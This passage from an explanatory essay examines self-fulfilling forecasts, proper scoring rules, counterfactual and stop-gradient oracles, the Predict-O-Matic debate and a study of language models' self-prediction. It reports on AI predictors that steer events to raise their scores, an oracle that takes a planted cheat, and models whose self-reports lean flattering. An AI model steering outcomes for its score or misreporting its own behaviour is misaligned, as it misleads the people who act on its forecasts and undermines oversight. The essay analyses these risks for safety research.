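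If L is below 1, there is only one correct forecast, p\*, and the error limits how far the report p can be from p\*. The distance from p to p\* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p\*. Because p\* equals f(p\*), the second distance is at most L times the distance from p to p\*. Rearranging shows that the report is within (error)/(1 − L) of the correct forecast. The table gives these limits in percentage points.

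| Largest slope of f | Error, quadratic | Distance from correct forecast, quadratic | Error, logarithmic | Distance from correct forecast, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 11.2 | 22.4 |

These are worst cases, and Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how close a forecaster might come to them. For two outcomes, they used straight-line response functions with slopes from 0 to 1. For slopes up to 0.5, the error reached the limit at some position of the fixed point. For steeper slopes, the largest error shrank again, because f is close to p for every forecast and no forecast can exceed 100%.

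They then considered events with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic score. They again used a linear f, which they generated by choosing five probability distributions at random, one for each outcome. Each distribution gives the true probabilities when the forecaster announces that outcome as certain. They generated 1,000 such functions and abandoned 52 because the search for the best report took more than two minutes, which left 948.

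The mean error was 0.100 and the median was 0.076. The mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152, with a median of 0.092. These are straight-line distances between whole forecasts, so 0.100 corresponds to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another, and 0.152 to moving about 11. The theoretical limit was far above the actual error in this setting, by 0.40 on average. The position of the fixed point predicted the error somewhat better than the strength of the forecaster's influence did. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from equal probabilities for all five outcomes.

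Substantial errors were common in these simulations, but the simulated world was built from random numbers. In it, announcing that one outcome is certain could make any of the five outcomes likely, whereas most real forecasts have weaker and less arbitrary effects. Real responses also need not be linear. The simulated forecaster knew f exactly, while economists and newspapers do not. The simulations therefore show that the theoretical effect need not be negligible, but they can't be used to estimate how large an actual forecaster's error would be.

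### Why one correct forecast is not enough

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a predictor only where the sole fixed point is desirable. This works only if the predictor reports fixed points, which a predictor that maximises its score generally does not do.

The predictor's report may also be far from the fixed point. At another bank, a forecast of up to 20% leaves the chance of a run at 20%, and each percentage point above that adds 0.97 points to the true chance. The only fixed point, and so the only correct forecast, is 20%, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.68. Forecasting a run with certainty makes the true chance 97.6% and has an expected score of 0.952, the highest available. Under the logarithmic score, the best report is about 99.5%, which makes the true chance about 97.2%.

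An accuracy check would show that the 100% forecast was off by only 2.4 percentage points, but announcing it made a run nearly five times as likely as announcing the correct forecast would have. The predictor made a fairly uncertain event nearly certain with little loss of accuracy.

This example is the mirror image of one in a proof by Oesterheld and colleagues. They show that if the response function's slope can be arbitrarily close to 1, while staying below it, then under any strictly proper scoring rule the highest-scoring report can be almost as far as possible from the only correct forecast. The proof starts with f(p) = p, where every forecast is correct and an extreme one scores best. It then changes f very slightly, so that only one forecast is correct but the extreme one's score barely changes.

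Having only one possible correct forecast is therefore reassuring only if the forecast's influence is also weak. If the slope of f never exceeds 0.1, the best report under the logarithmic score is within 2.5 percentage points of the correct one, which may well be good enough. If the slope may be close to 1, the guarantee is worthless. The limit on the slope must also hold for forecasts that nobody has announced. Depositors who have ignored small changes in a newspaper's forecasts for years may react strongly the first time it predicts that a run is certain.

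### Changing the scoring rule

The error depends on the ratio g(p)/g′(p), and for events with two outcomes, some rules make this ratio small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, g(p) = e^(Kp) for some number K. The ratio is then 1/K, so the error is at most L/K. In the concert example, L is 0.3, and with K = 30 the critic's best report is 71.4% while the true chance is 70.4%.

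The stakes, however, vary enormously with the true probability. With K = 30, the rule penalizes a small misreport about 150 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Between true probabilities of 90% and 10%, the ratio is about 26 billion. A human forecaster would have millions of dollars at stake in some cases and less than a cent in others. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to predict accurately only where the stakes are high. For the bank-run function, whose slope reaches about 1.25, keeping the error within one percentage point would require K = 125, and the ratio between 90% and 10% would exceed 10⁴³.

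A better scoring rule can't remove this problem entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any rule that guarantees a small enough error, the penalty for a misreport of a fixed size must vary greatly with the true probability. For a given L, this variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With L = 0.3 and a permitted error of a tenth of a percentage point, their formula implies that the largest penalty is at least 23,000 times the smallest, even among probabilities between 25% and 75%. With a permitted error of one percentage point, the formula's minimum ratio is below 1, so it doesn't exclude a rule whose penalties vary only moderately.

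The exponential rule also makes the forecaster prefer some correct forecasts to others. G rises with p, so the forecaster scores higher when the event is likely. At the bank, the best report would be close to 90%. Reversing the rule to give higher scores for low probabilities would move the best report close to 10%. That might be welcome, but whoever sets the rule must know beforehand which outcome is better. The forecaster also then has a strong incentive to prevent the run as well as to predict it.

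With three or more outcomes, even extreme stakes don't help. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any limit L on the forecaster's influence, there is some level of error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and the graph of G is a curved surface above it. The forecaster can move the report sideways along a contour line, which keeps G the same. If this movement shifts the true probabilities uphill through f, the forecaster gains from the misreport. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so there is no sideways direction.

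The proof gives a small lower bound on the unavoidable error. For weak influence, the bound is about 0.013L, measured as the distance between whole forecasts, or around 0.001 when L = 0.1. The true minimum may be larger. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee perfect honesty, but not how close the best rule could come.

### Scoring only the gap

Boeken and colleagues reach another impossibility result from a different starting point. Their solution to the epidemic problem is to make a separate forecast for each policy. A correct forecast then exists as long as the forecast affects the number of cases only through the choice of policy. But the forecaster may still have a reason not to give the correct forecast.

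Suppose the chance of many cases is 50% without social distancing and 5% with it. The authorities will impose distancing only if the forecaster says the chance with distancing is 3% or less. If the forecaster honestly announces 50% and 5%, the authorities do nothing and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.5. If the forecaster announces 3% instead of 5%, the authorities impose distancing and the expected score improves to about 0.904, even though the forecast is wrong about the policy they adopt.

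Boeken and colleagues' theorem applies to every scoring rule, including the quadratic and logarithmic scores, that gives some wrong forecast of a predictable outcome a better score than the right forecast of a less predictable one. Under any such rule, forecasts could influence the choice of policy in a way that stops a correct forecast from being the best report, even if every policy always has some chance of being adopted. The proof uses a contrived decision-maker who favours the predictable policy only after reading one particular wrong forecast. A given rule may therefore work well with a particular decision-maker, but nobody can rely on it without knowing how that person will react.

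Their remedy is to remove the quadratic score's penalty for uncertainty, because the forecaster misreports to reduce it. This leaves only the penalty for the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces, (p − f(p))². The critic's penalty is then 0.011 for announcing 85% and zero for announcing 70%. An honest forecaster does equally well whether the event is predictable or not, which no strictly proper rule applied to a single outcome can achieve.

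The person paying the forecaster doesn't know f(p), but can estimate the gap if the same forecast applies to at least two independent outcomes. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if the event happens on the first and second occasion and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

is exactly (f(p) − p)², because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. For n outcomes, of which a fraction m are positive, Boeken and colleagues give the estimate (m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1), which for two outcomes equals the product above. They prove that an unbiased estimate such as this makes a correct forecast the best report whenever one exists. They also give a version for quantities such as temperatures.

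This repair does not determine which correct forecast the forecaster will choose. At the bank, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected penalty of zero, including the 60% forecast that the quadratic score made unattractive. Where no forecast is correct, as in the original epidemic example, the method can only pick the least inaccurate one, which is 50%, after which there are certain to be many cases.

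The estimate is also noisy. If the critic announces 85%, a single pair of concerts produces a penalty anywhere from −0.13 to 0.72, while the expected advantage of honesty is only 0.011. Honesty still scores best on average, but a system trained on its scores might need a great many pairs to learn this.

A bigger limitation is that the method needs repeated outcomes. With only one outcome, the expected value of any score is linear in the true probability, but the squared gap is quadratic, so no formula can estimate the gap unless the scorer already knows something about f. The method could suit a hospital that gives the same risk forecast to many similar patients, but not a forecast of whether a particular bank will fail, which has only one outcome.

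Using two similar banks instead works only if their outcomes are independent. Suppose depositors at both banks read the same forecast, and either both banks suffer a run or neither does. Then y₁ and y₂ are always equal, and the product becomes (y₁ − p)², which is the ordinary quadratic penalty, so the forecaster again gains by making a run more certain. If the banks are only partly linked, part of that incentive returns. The method is therefore least suitable for a panic that spreads from bank to bank, which is also when a forecast may do the most damage.

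## How a predictor can come to steer events unasked

The concert critic announced 85% instead of 70% because the critic knew how audiences respond to forecasts and wanted the highest score. Developers rarely build that aim into a forecasting system. They adjust a model until its predictions fit recorded outcomes, then use it to predict future ones. The model may still act like the critic, depending on which factors determine its answers.

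### What a predictor considers

An influence-blind predictor, which ignores the effects of its own answer, may contain as much knowledge as an influence-aware one. As Rubi and Johannes describe it, a blind predictor can accurately model the world, including the computer it runs on and the people who read that computer's forecasts, but it does not connect that computer with the answer it is now choosing.

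A predictor can account for its own influence without maximising its score. Rubi and Johannes give an example in which a forecast of either 80% or 30% would be correct if announced. A predictor that maximises its expected score announces 80%, because it is closer to certainty. A predictor that simply reports its own probabilities could announce either, so something else must determine which one it announces.

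Predictors also differ in how far ahead they look. A short-sighted predictor, called myopic in the literature, optimizes only its score on the present question. A far-sighted one may give a poor answer now to get easier questions later. It gains from a rapid stream of easy questions if it maximizes total successes, and from never being asked anything again if it minimizes total errors.

| Predictor | What it might do in the bank-run example |
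|---|---|
| Influence-blind | Reports the chance of a run that it expects, treating the newspaper's forecast as a fact about the world like any other |
| Influence-aware, short-sighted, score-maximising | Announces that a run is certain, because this scores highest |
| Influence-aware, far-sighted, score-maximising | Accepts a worse score today if its answer leaves a banking system that is easier to predict |

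Short-sightedness limits steering but does not prevent it, since every misreport in the previous section came from a forecaster who cared about only one question. Rubi and Johannes suggest that the remaining danger may be modest, because people usually won't help bring about a predicted outcome that they can see is bad for them. They note an exception when acting on the forecast makes sense for each person separately, such as selling shares before an expected fall. Bank runs are another example.

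A predictor can also fail to stay short-sighted. If it is optimizing for its earlier forecasts to prove right, it can use today's answer to bring about what it predicted last week. And if it treats its own choice as evidence about what its copies will choose, it might give an answer that scores slightly worse on its own question because it expects the copies to do the same and all of them to gain.

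### Four routes to steering

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways steering could arise even if developers never train a model on the effects of its predictions.

A model may choose its answer by generating several candidates, estimating the score of each and giving the best one, either because developers built it that way or because it learned to in training. On historical questions, this search always leads to the honest answer. Once people begin to act on the answers, the same search leads to whichever answer will score best given its effect on events, even if that answer isn't honest.

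Selection among competing predictors can produce steering even if none of them considers its own influence. Suppose many towns each have a bank like the one in the earlier example and a newspaper with a fixed habit. Some newspapers always announce a 10% chance of a run, and their average quadratic score is 0.82. Others always announce that a run is certain, and they average 0.892. If a publisher keeps replacing low-scoring newspapers with copies of high-scoring ones, those that always predict a run will take over. Developers sometimes select among models this way, using a method called population-based training, and competition between firms could have the same effect. Krueger and co-authors built small tests for such hidden incentives.

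A model may also be trained only on historical data and then used in a setting where it has information that its answers affect events. Its training does not determine what it will do there.

Hudson's last route is training without gradients. Ordinary gradient training calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would have altered the error, with the recorded outcome held fixed. A trial-and-error method instead makes a change, measures the new error and keeps the change if the error fell, even if it fell because the new forecasts changed the event.

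In a toy experiment, Hudson deliberately supplied the incentive. A model forecast which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, and a simulated user with random preferences mostly chose the actions that looked best. The training calculation included the forecasts' effect on the user's choice. The model became very accurate about the actions the user chose. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and at about that point the user stopped benefiting from further training.

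Hudson explains this as a self-reinforcing process. If the model is badly wrong about an action, it lowers its error by making that action look unattractive, so that the user avoids it. Correcting the forecast could make the user choose the action more often, which would weaken the incentive to correct it. In Hudson's experiment, removing the effect on the user's choice from the calculation reduced steering in a model that already steered, but making forecasters compete reduced it faster and further. The experiment shows that users can be worse off when a model gains accuracy by steering, but not how often developers would create the incentive by accident.

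### Armstrong's four oracles

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the counterfactual oracle, compared four designs in a simulation small enough to follow in full. On each turn an oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and then the world produces a number y. The oracle's loss is (x − y)², so lower is better. The average outcome after an announcement of x is

- f(x) = 2x + 2 for x up to −1,
- f(x) = x + 1 for x from −1 to 1,
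- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for x above 1.

The outcomes vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0 for x up to −2.5, 1 for x between −2.5 and 1, and x for x above 1. Armstrong also put a cheat in a tiny region around x = 2.5, representing an answer that gets perfect accuracy by hacking the system or tricking a person. The expected loss is the squared gap between x and f(x) plus the variance of the outcome.

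| Announcement | Average outcome | Standard deviation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 (the cheat) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Apart from the cheat, the fixed points are −2 and 4. Among the predictions that look honest, −2.5 has the lowest loss. It is not a fixed point, but it is close to −2 and leads to a perfectly predictable outcome.

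The first oracle was influence-blind. It began with a random number, then announced the average of all outcomes so far. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 turns each. In 69.3% of the runs it settled at 4, with a loss of 16. In the other 30.7% it reached −5, the lowest answer allowed, and stayed there with a loss of 9 because the outcomes kept averaging −8. Without that limit, its answers would have fallen forever. In both groups the loss was higher at the end than in the early turns, when the oracle was still learning.

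The second oracle was influence-aware but could announce only the 11 whole numbers. It tried each in rotation for 1,000 turns, then spent the remaining 9,000 repeating whichever had the lowest average loss so far. It chose −2 in 50.3% of 1,000 runs and −3 in the other 49.7%. Announcing −2 is right on average but leaves the outcome uncertain, while announcing −3 is always wrong by exactly 1. Both have an expected loss of 1, so luck during the trial period decided which one the oracle chose.

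The third oracle worked in the same way but could choose among 101 numbers, spaced 0.1 apart. It found both the low loss at −2.5 and the cheat at 2.5, and after the trial period it announced only 2.5. The simulation shows that an oracle searching for low loss will use a cheat if its range of answers includes one. It doesn't show how common such answers are, because Armstrong put this one there himself.

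The fourth was a counterfactual oracle, which learned only from a randomly chosen tenth of the turns. On those turns the program erased its answer and announced 0 instead, so the answer had no effect. The average outcome after an announcement of 0 is 1, and the oracle soon settled on that answer. Armstrong reports that its loss fell to zero, but his formula leaves out the unavoidable variance of 1. The cheat could not help this oracle, because it works only if people see the answer. When people saw its answer of 1, the average outcome was 2, so they had to read the answer as an estimate of what would have happened if the program had erased it.

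### Fixed points that nobody chose

The blind oracle's results follow from its method of averaging. If xₙ is its answer on turn n and yₙ is the outcome, its next answer is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (yₙ − xₙ)/n.

On average the answer moves by (f(x) − x)/n. It rises when x is between −2 and 4, where f(x) is above x, and falls when x is below −2 or above 4, so −2 is a tipping point. The first answer was equally likely to be anywhere from −5 to 5, and 70% of that range lies above −2, close to the share of runs that ended at 4. The average movement doesn't depend on the standard deviation, so the oracle drifts towards 4 even though outcomes are least predictable around there.

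Machine learning researchers study the same loop on a larger scale. A company fits a model to its data, uses it, collects new data that the model has influenced, and fits the model again. *Performative Prediction* gives a condition under which this retraining settles at a single stable model. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss. Retraining settles if ε < γ/β, and each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, the same limit on influence that made step-by-step correction work for the wheat forecast.

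The calculus shows where retraining and score-seeking part ways. For an event with true probability f(p) after a forecast of p, the expected squared error is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), and its slope is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term comes from the gap between the forecast and the truth, and the second comes from the forecast's power to change the truth. A developer can remove the second term with a stop-gradient, which makes the training program treat the outcome as a fixed number. Training on recorded outcomes does this automatically, because the record contains only a 0 or 1 and doesn't show how a different forecast would have changed it.

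For the concert critic, whose only correct forecast was 70%, the full slope at 70% is 0.3 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.12, so raising the forecast lowers the expected error, up to 85%. With a stop-gradient, the slope at 70% is zero and the forecast stays there. Treutlein and Hudson study several settings of this type in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. They find that the only equilibria in the game they analyse are fixed points. They conclude that a stop-gradient oracle could be safer than a score-maximising one if there is a single fixed point and it is safe, or if a fixed point picked at random is likely to be safe.

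The bank meets neither condition, but the stop-gradient is still the better choice there. If the first guess is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, step-by-step correction with the stop-gradient ends at 10% in six cases out of ten and at 90% in the other four, whereas maximising the score always leads to the panic.

A stop-gradient controls how training changes a model. If the trained model searches for answers that score highly, the search may still take the answers' effects into account, and the stop-gradient does not prevent this.

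### The Predict-O-Matic debate

In 2019, Abram Demski wrote a parable about a company with a general prediction machine, the Predict-O-Matic, whose staff argue over what it will do. An intern points out that several predictions may each come true if announced, so the machine needs some way of selecting one. A mathematician replies that the machine only moves its outputs towards what has happened, and that its predictions might cycle as easily as settle on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit by correcting the price.

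In a market, a trader who can influence an event profits most from an outcome that surprises everybody else. If parts of the machine compete for credit as traders do, they might gain by making the world less predictable, which is the opposite of what the critic does. Demski called this a speculative conjecture and wrote that he did not particularly trust his own reasoning. He intended the parable to end with none of its characters having got it right.

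John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that the machine would be safe from this problem by default, because current learning programs treat data about themselves like any other data. Such a predictor might have data showing that a machine called the Predict-O-Matic exists and is usually right, but give that machine no special treatment. Maxwell called it a dualist because it in effect models the world as if it were separate from it.

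He supported this with the example of a stock analyst who believes that Acme's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that investors will read the column and sell, making the prediction wrong, and so looks for a column that will still be true after people read it. Maxwell argued that this check is an extra step. A plain predictor passes data through a model once and reports the result. It cannot use its own answer as evidence, because it has not produced the answer yet.

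To forecast its own next forecast, such a predictor must simulate itself, and the simulated copy must simulate another copy, and so on without end. Maxwell thought the predictor would either fail or fall back on a rough description of itself, and he saw no obvious danger in either outcome. He offered $100 for a clear account of what could go wrong.

Evan Hubinger answered that training favours simple models. He argued that a model that predicts the world and also contains a description of its own predicting holds the same information twice. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and such a model would identify itself with the predictor in its picture of the world. Maxwell accepted that a predictor might find itself unusually easy to model, but denied that it would therefore recognise itself. He compared this to a person who knows how staplers work but doesn't realise that the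 stapler they saw in two rooms is the same one. The two did not reach agreement.

Lukas Finnveden objected that the answer depends on when training happens. If the machine learns from a finished set of records, its predictions cannot change the data. If it makes public forecasts and learns from the results, a version that finds self-fulfilling answers will tend to outperform one that does not, and training will favour it. Maxwell replied that this was closer to reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions earn reward, and was not the design he had in mind. Finnveden worried that developers might build such a system anyway, believing they were doing ordinary prediction.

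Vanessa Kosoy gave an example in which the predictor has no self-awareness. Each round, it announces A or B. A happens 99% of the time when it announces A, and B always happens when it announces B. The predictor wrongly assumes that A has a fixed chance of happening, estimates that chance from experience, and announces A with that probability. If it announces A in a share s of rounds, A happens in a share 0.99s. The estimate is stable only if s = 0.99s, which means s = 0, so in the long run the predictor always announces B.

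The long-run result takes extremely long to appear. With a starting belief that favors neither answer, the expected chance of announcing A is still about 44% after a million rounds, and where any single run stands by then depends largely on luck in the early rounds. A small difference between two nearly self-fulfilling answers may therefore decide which one wins in theory but make almost no difference over any realistic period.

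Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, who showed how a predictor's rough description of itself can do harm. Suppose the predictor believes that the box on the desk, which is the predictor itself, always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Its owner asks how likely some digital records are to survive for 100 years. The answer affects how much effort the owner spends on protecting them, and if digital records are unsafe, people use more paper and so more paperclips. The predictor therefore expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, and it gives that number because the number would be correct once announced. Its answers make its belief about the box true, although it has no interest in paperclips. Bunthut did not explain how a predictor would acquire such a belief, so the example shows that this could happen, not that it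 is likely.

In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell himself described three ways for a predictor without self-awareness to reach a fixed point.

- It may believe in some other predictor that is always right. If it revises its story of the future until the parts agree, a story in which that predictor announces something false will look implausible, and the revisions will tend to end at a self-fulfilling forecast.
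- It may simulate itself with too low an estimate of its own computing power, so that a copy deep inside the simulation crashes first. The copy above predicts a world without a forecast, the next copy predicts how people respond to that prediction, and each further layer adds one round of correction.
- Its operators may ask the same question repeatedly. If the predictor learns each time how people are reacting to its last answer, the answers can shift until one holds.

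When a reader asked for more detail on the first of these, Maxwell conceded that it was not certain to happen. Changing the forecast to match the events may change the events, so that the two no longer match. He still thought that a good search for plausible stories would tend to end at fixed points, because they are among the most plausible stories. For example, a program could write a million stories, each with a different forecast from the trusted predictor, and keep only the fixed points, where the forecast comes true.

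Maxwell's original proposal is therefore no guarantee, since a predictor can arrive at a self-fulfilling answer without any concept of itself. But his examples do not turn a blind predictor into the critic. In the second and third examples, the predictor stops at whatever fixed point the corrections reach, without comparing scores. His argument is still a reason to doubt that a plain predictor will deliberately look for the most predictable future.

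### Why past data cannot settle the matter

Most of the debate was about what a predictor would do by default, which can't be determined from the usual training data. *Anticipating performativity by predicting from predictions* points out that standard supervised learning methods assume a fixed source of data that predictions don't affect. On such data f is flat, so honest predictions score best, and a score-maximising predictor gives the same answers as an influence-blind one.

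More records of the same type do not help distinguish the two predictors. They will score equally well if a bank regulator tests them on 10,000 past banks, or on 10,000 new ones with the forecasts sealed until the outcomes are known.

Which of the two predictors training produces depends on the training method's bias among models that fit the data equally well. Rubi and Johannes argue that simplicity favours honest reporting. Both predictors must calculate the probabilities, but a score-maximiser must then calculate which report would score highest, and in training this extra step never improves the result. The argument is plausible for a model that learns only to forecast, but weaker if the model has already learned to compare options for some other task, because the extra step may then add almost no complexity.

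Developers might try to avoid the problem by never training on a forecast that people saw before the event. *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* describes this as the core of the counterfactual oracle, but objects that a superintelligent model could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling answers exist, even if it never encountered one in training. Historical records would make that easier, since they describe bank runs, market panics and the forecasts that preceded them. A model could know that an answer would fulfil itself without preferring it for that reason. The precaution ensures that training never rewards that preference, but it cannot guarantee that the model lacks it.

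Data from forecasts that people read and acted on could distinguish the two predictors. But if training then credits the model for changing the event, collecting the data may create the behaviour it was meant to detect.

### How well language models predict themselves

The debate was partly about whether a predictor would have a useful model of itself, and researchers can now measure something close to that. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared language models' statements about their own behaviour with their actual behaviour. It used nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve model set-ups from six companies. Six of the set-ups were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without a reasoning mode.

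One set of tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean the predictions were no guide. They then averaged the correlations over models and tests.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
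|---|---|
| The model is asked about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model is asked about itself and shown its own past rates | 0.19 |
| The model is asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model is asked about AI agents in general and shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models are asked about themselves and shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
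| The measured behaviour of the other models, with no questions asked | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself correlated only slightly better with its own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25). The frontier models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement. When models had only a description of the situation and a high rate would be harmful, asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general clearly lowered the rates they predicted, by about 15 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave, with a flattering bias when asked about themselves.

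They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour and ran into the retraining loop described above. The models got better at predicting themselves, but the training changed the behaviour they were predicting. On a measure of the tendency to agree, Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.05, and its predictions nearly matched its new behaviour after one round. Llama-3.3-70B shifted by 0.27, and its predictions partly matched its behaviour from before training.

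Following earlier work by Binder and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict features of their next response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new types of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. The models hardly improved at predicting their general tendencies. But the skill they did learn, predicting their next answer, is the more relevant one for Maxwell's hall of mirrors.

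Poor self-prediction is weak evidence that a model will not steer events. To choose an answer for its effect, a model needs to know how readers will respond to each possible answer, which the study did not test. It doesn't need to know its own habits, because it can consider the possible answers one at a time. Steering can also arise without self-knowledge, through selection among newspapers or through repeated retraining. The rough self-description in Bunthut's example could come from a general theory of AI assistants.

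The results bear more directly on one easy check, which is to ask a model whether it would ever choose a forecast for its effect on events. In the behaviours Blandfort and Pawar studied, models' reports about themselves were unreliable and leaned towards the reassuring answer, so a denial should count for little. However, they did not study forecasting, and they could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

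## Forecasts an agent makes about itself

In the examples so far, a forecaster announced a probability and other people reacted to it. Sometimes the forecaster is also the subject of the forecast. A climber's confidence can affect whether the climber clears a gap, even if nobody else knows about it. The response function f(x) then depends on the person's own degree of belief x, not on an announcement.

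The philosopher Hilary Greaves published several cases of this type in 2013, and *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, by Konek and Levinstein, works through them in detail. In one case, Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, trying to find the courage to jump. Confidence helps him so much that his chance of success equals his degree of belief that he will succeed. So f(x) = x, and every degree of belief is self-consistent.

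In the Promotion example, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who seem unsure of themselves, and Alice can't hide what she thinks. If her degree of belief that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. The only self-consistent belief is 50%.

### Judging a belief by its effects or by its fit

One way to judge a belief is to ask how accurate a person would be after adopting it. If Bob is x confident, he succeeds with probability x and is then wrong by 1 − x. Otherwise he fails and is wrong by x. His expected squared error is

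x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x),

which is zero only at 0 and 1. By this standard, Bob should be certain of something, but certainty that he will fall is as good as certainty that he will get across. Alice's expected squared error is (1 − x)³ + x³, which is lowest at 50%.

The other way is to compare a belief with the chance it has actually produced. If Alice is 20% confident, her chance is 80%, so she should regard 80% as a more accurate belief than her own. If she moves to 80%, her chance drops to 20%, and she should prefer 20% again. 50% is the only belief that gives her no reason to prefer a different one. Bob's belief always matches his chance, so he may hold any degree of belief.

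These two standards correspond to two ways of training a predictor. Judging by effects selects the report that scores highest, while judging by fit compares beliefs with the outcome held fixed, as a stop-gradient does.

Konek and Levinstein defend the standard of fit with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the notes. Konek and Levinstein think that beliefs are like the detective's notes, which are good if they match the world. Adopting a belief is an act, which is good if it has good effects. A person who adopts a belief for its effects may be acting sensibly, but that doesn't make the belief reasonable.

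Imps is Greaves's most awkward case for the standard of effects. Emily is in a garden and can plainly see a child in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her confidence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x.

If Emily believes her eyes, each of the ten children in the summerhouse has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best forecast is then 50% for each, which gives a total expected squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can predict this with certainty. Her total error is then only 1, all of it from being wrong about the child in front of her. If x is her confidence that this child is there, the total is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 0. This result requires more than four children in the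 summerhouse. With exactly four, every value of x would give a total of 1, and with fewer, Emily would do best to believe her eyes.

Most people think Emily would be irrational to take this "epistemic bribe". She would be irrational by the standard of fit, because the chance that there is a child in front of her is 1 whatever she believes. Critics reply that Emily would be less accurate if she followed this standard. Konek and Levinstein answer by comparing her case to choosing a birthday present for your partner. You could make sure she gets what she wants by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. Paying attention to what she already wants is a better way to choose a present, even though it may produce a worse match.

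*Counterfactualism Handout* defends a view that conflicts with the rule that you should believe what is likely given your evidence. It relates the view to Barnett's idea that you may assert whatever would be likely enough to be true if you asserted it. It also tries to answer the objection about bribes. That objection does not apply to Leap, where Bob has only one belief to consider and so is not accepting one false belief to gain several true ones.

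In a variant that Konek and Levinstein call Promotion\*, Alice will be promoted if her confidence that she will be promoted is below 50%, and will not be if it is 50% or higher. This response function jumps, like the one in the epidemic example, and has no fixed point.

| Case | Most accurate belief to adopt | Belief that fits the chance it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 0% or 100% | Any |
| Promotion | 50% | 50% |
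| Imps (the child in plain view) | 0% | 100% |
| Promotion\* | 50% | None |

Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice will be irrational in Promotion\* whatever she believes. They compare her to Betsy, who must press one of two buttons that detect her preferences. If she prefers button A, it pays her $50 and B pays $100. If she prefers B, the amounts are reversed. If she has no preference, A pays $10 and B pays nothing. Whichever attitude she takes, she ought to have had a different one. Konek and Levinstein blame the situation for this, not their theory of rationality.

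Their argument is convincing for Emily, but it is about beliefs, and publishing a forecast is an act. A forecaster can believe one number and announce another. So even if the standard of fit is right for beliefs, it gives a forecaster who is paid for accuracy no reason to announce the number they believe.

### James on the climber's leap

The philosopher William James used a leap like Bob's in *The Sentiment of Rationality*, an essay in his 1897 collection *The Will to Believe*. A climber in the Alps can escape his position only by a dangerous jump. He has never made such a jump and has no evidence that he can. If he trusts himself, his confidence steadies him and he may well succeed, but if he hesitates until he is exhausted and then jumps in despair, he falls. James thought the climber would be wise to believe what he wants to be true, since his belief is one of the conditions of its coming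 true.

James was arguing against W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The climber can't follow Clifford's advice by waiting for better evidence, because the evidence depends on what he believes. In Leap, the standard of fit supports James, since full confidence would be correct once Bob had it. But Bob's reason to choose certain success over certain failure is that he wants to live, since neither fit nor accuracy gives him a reason to prefer success.

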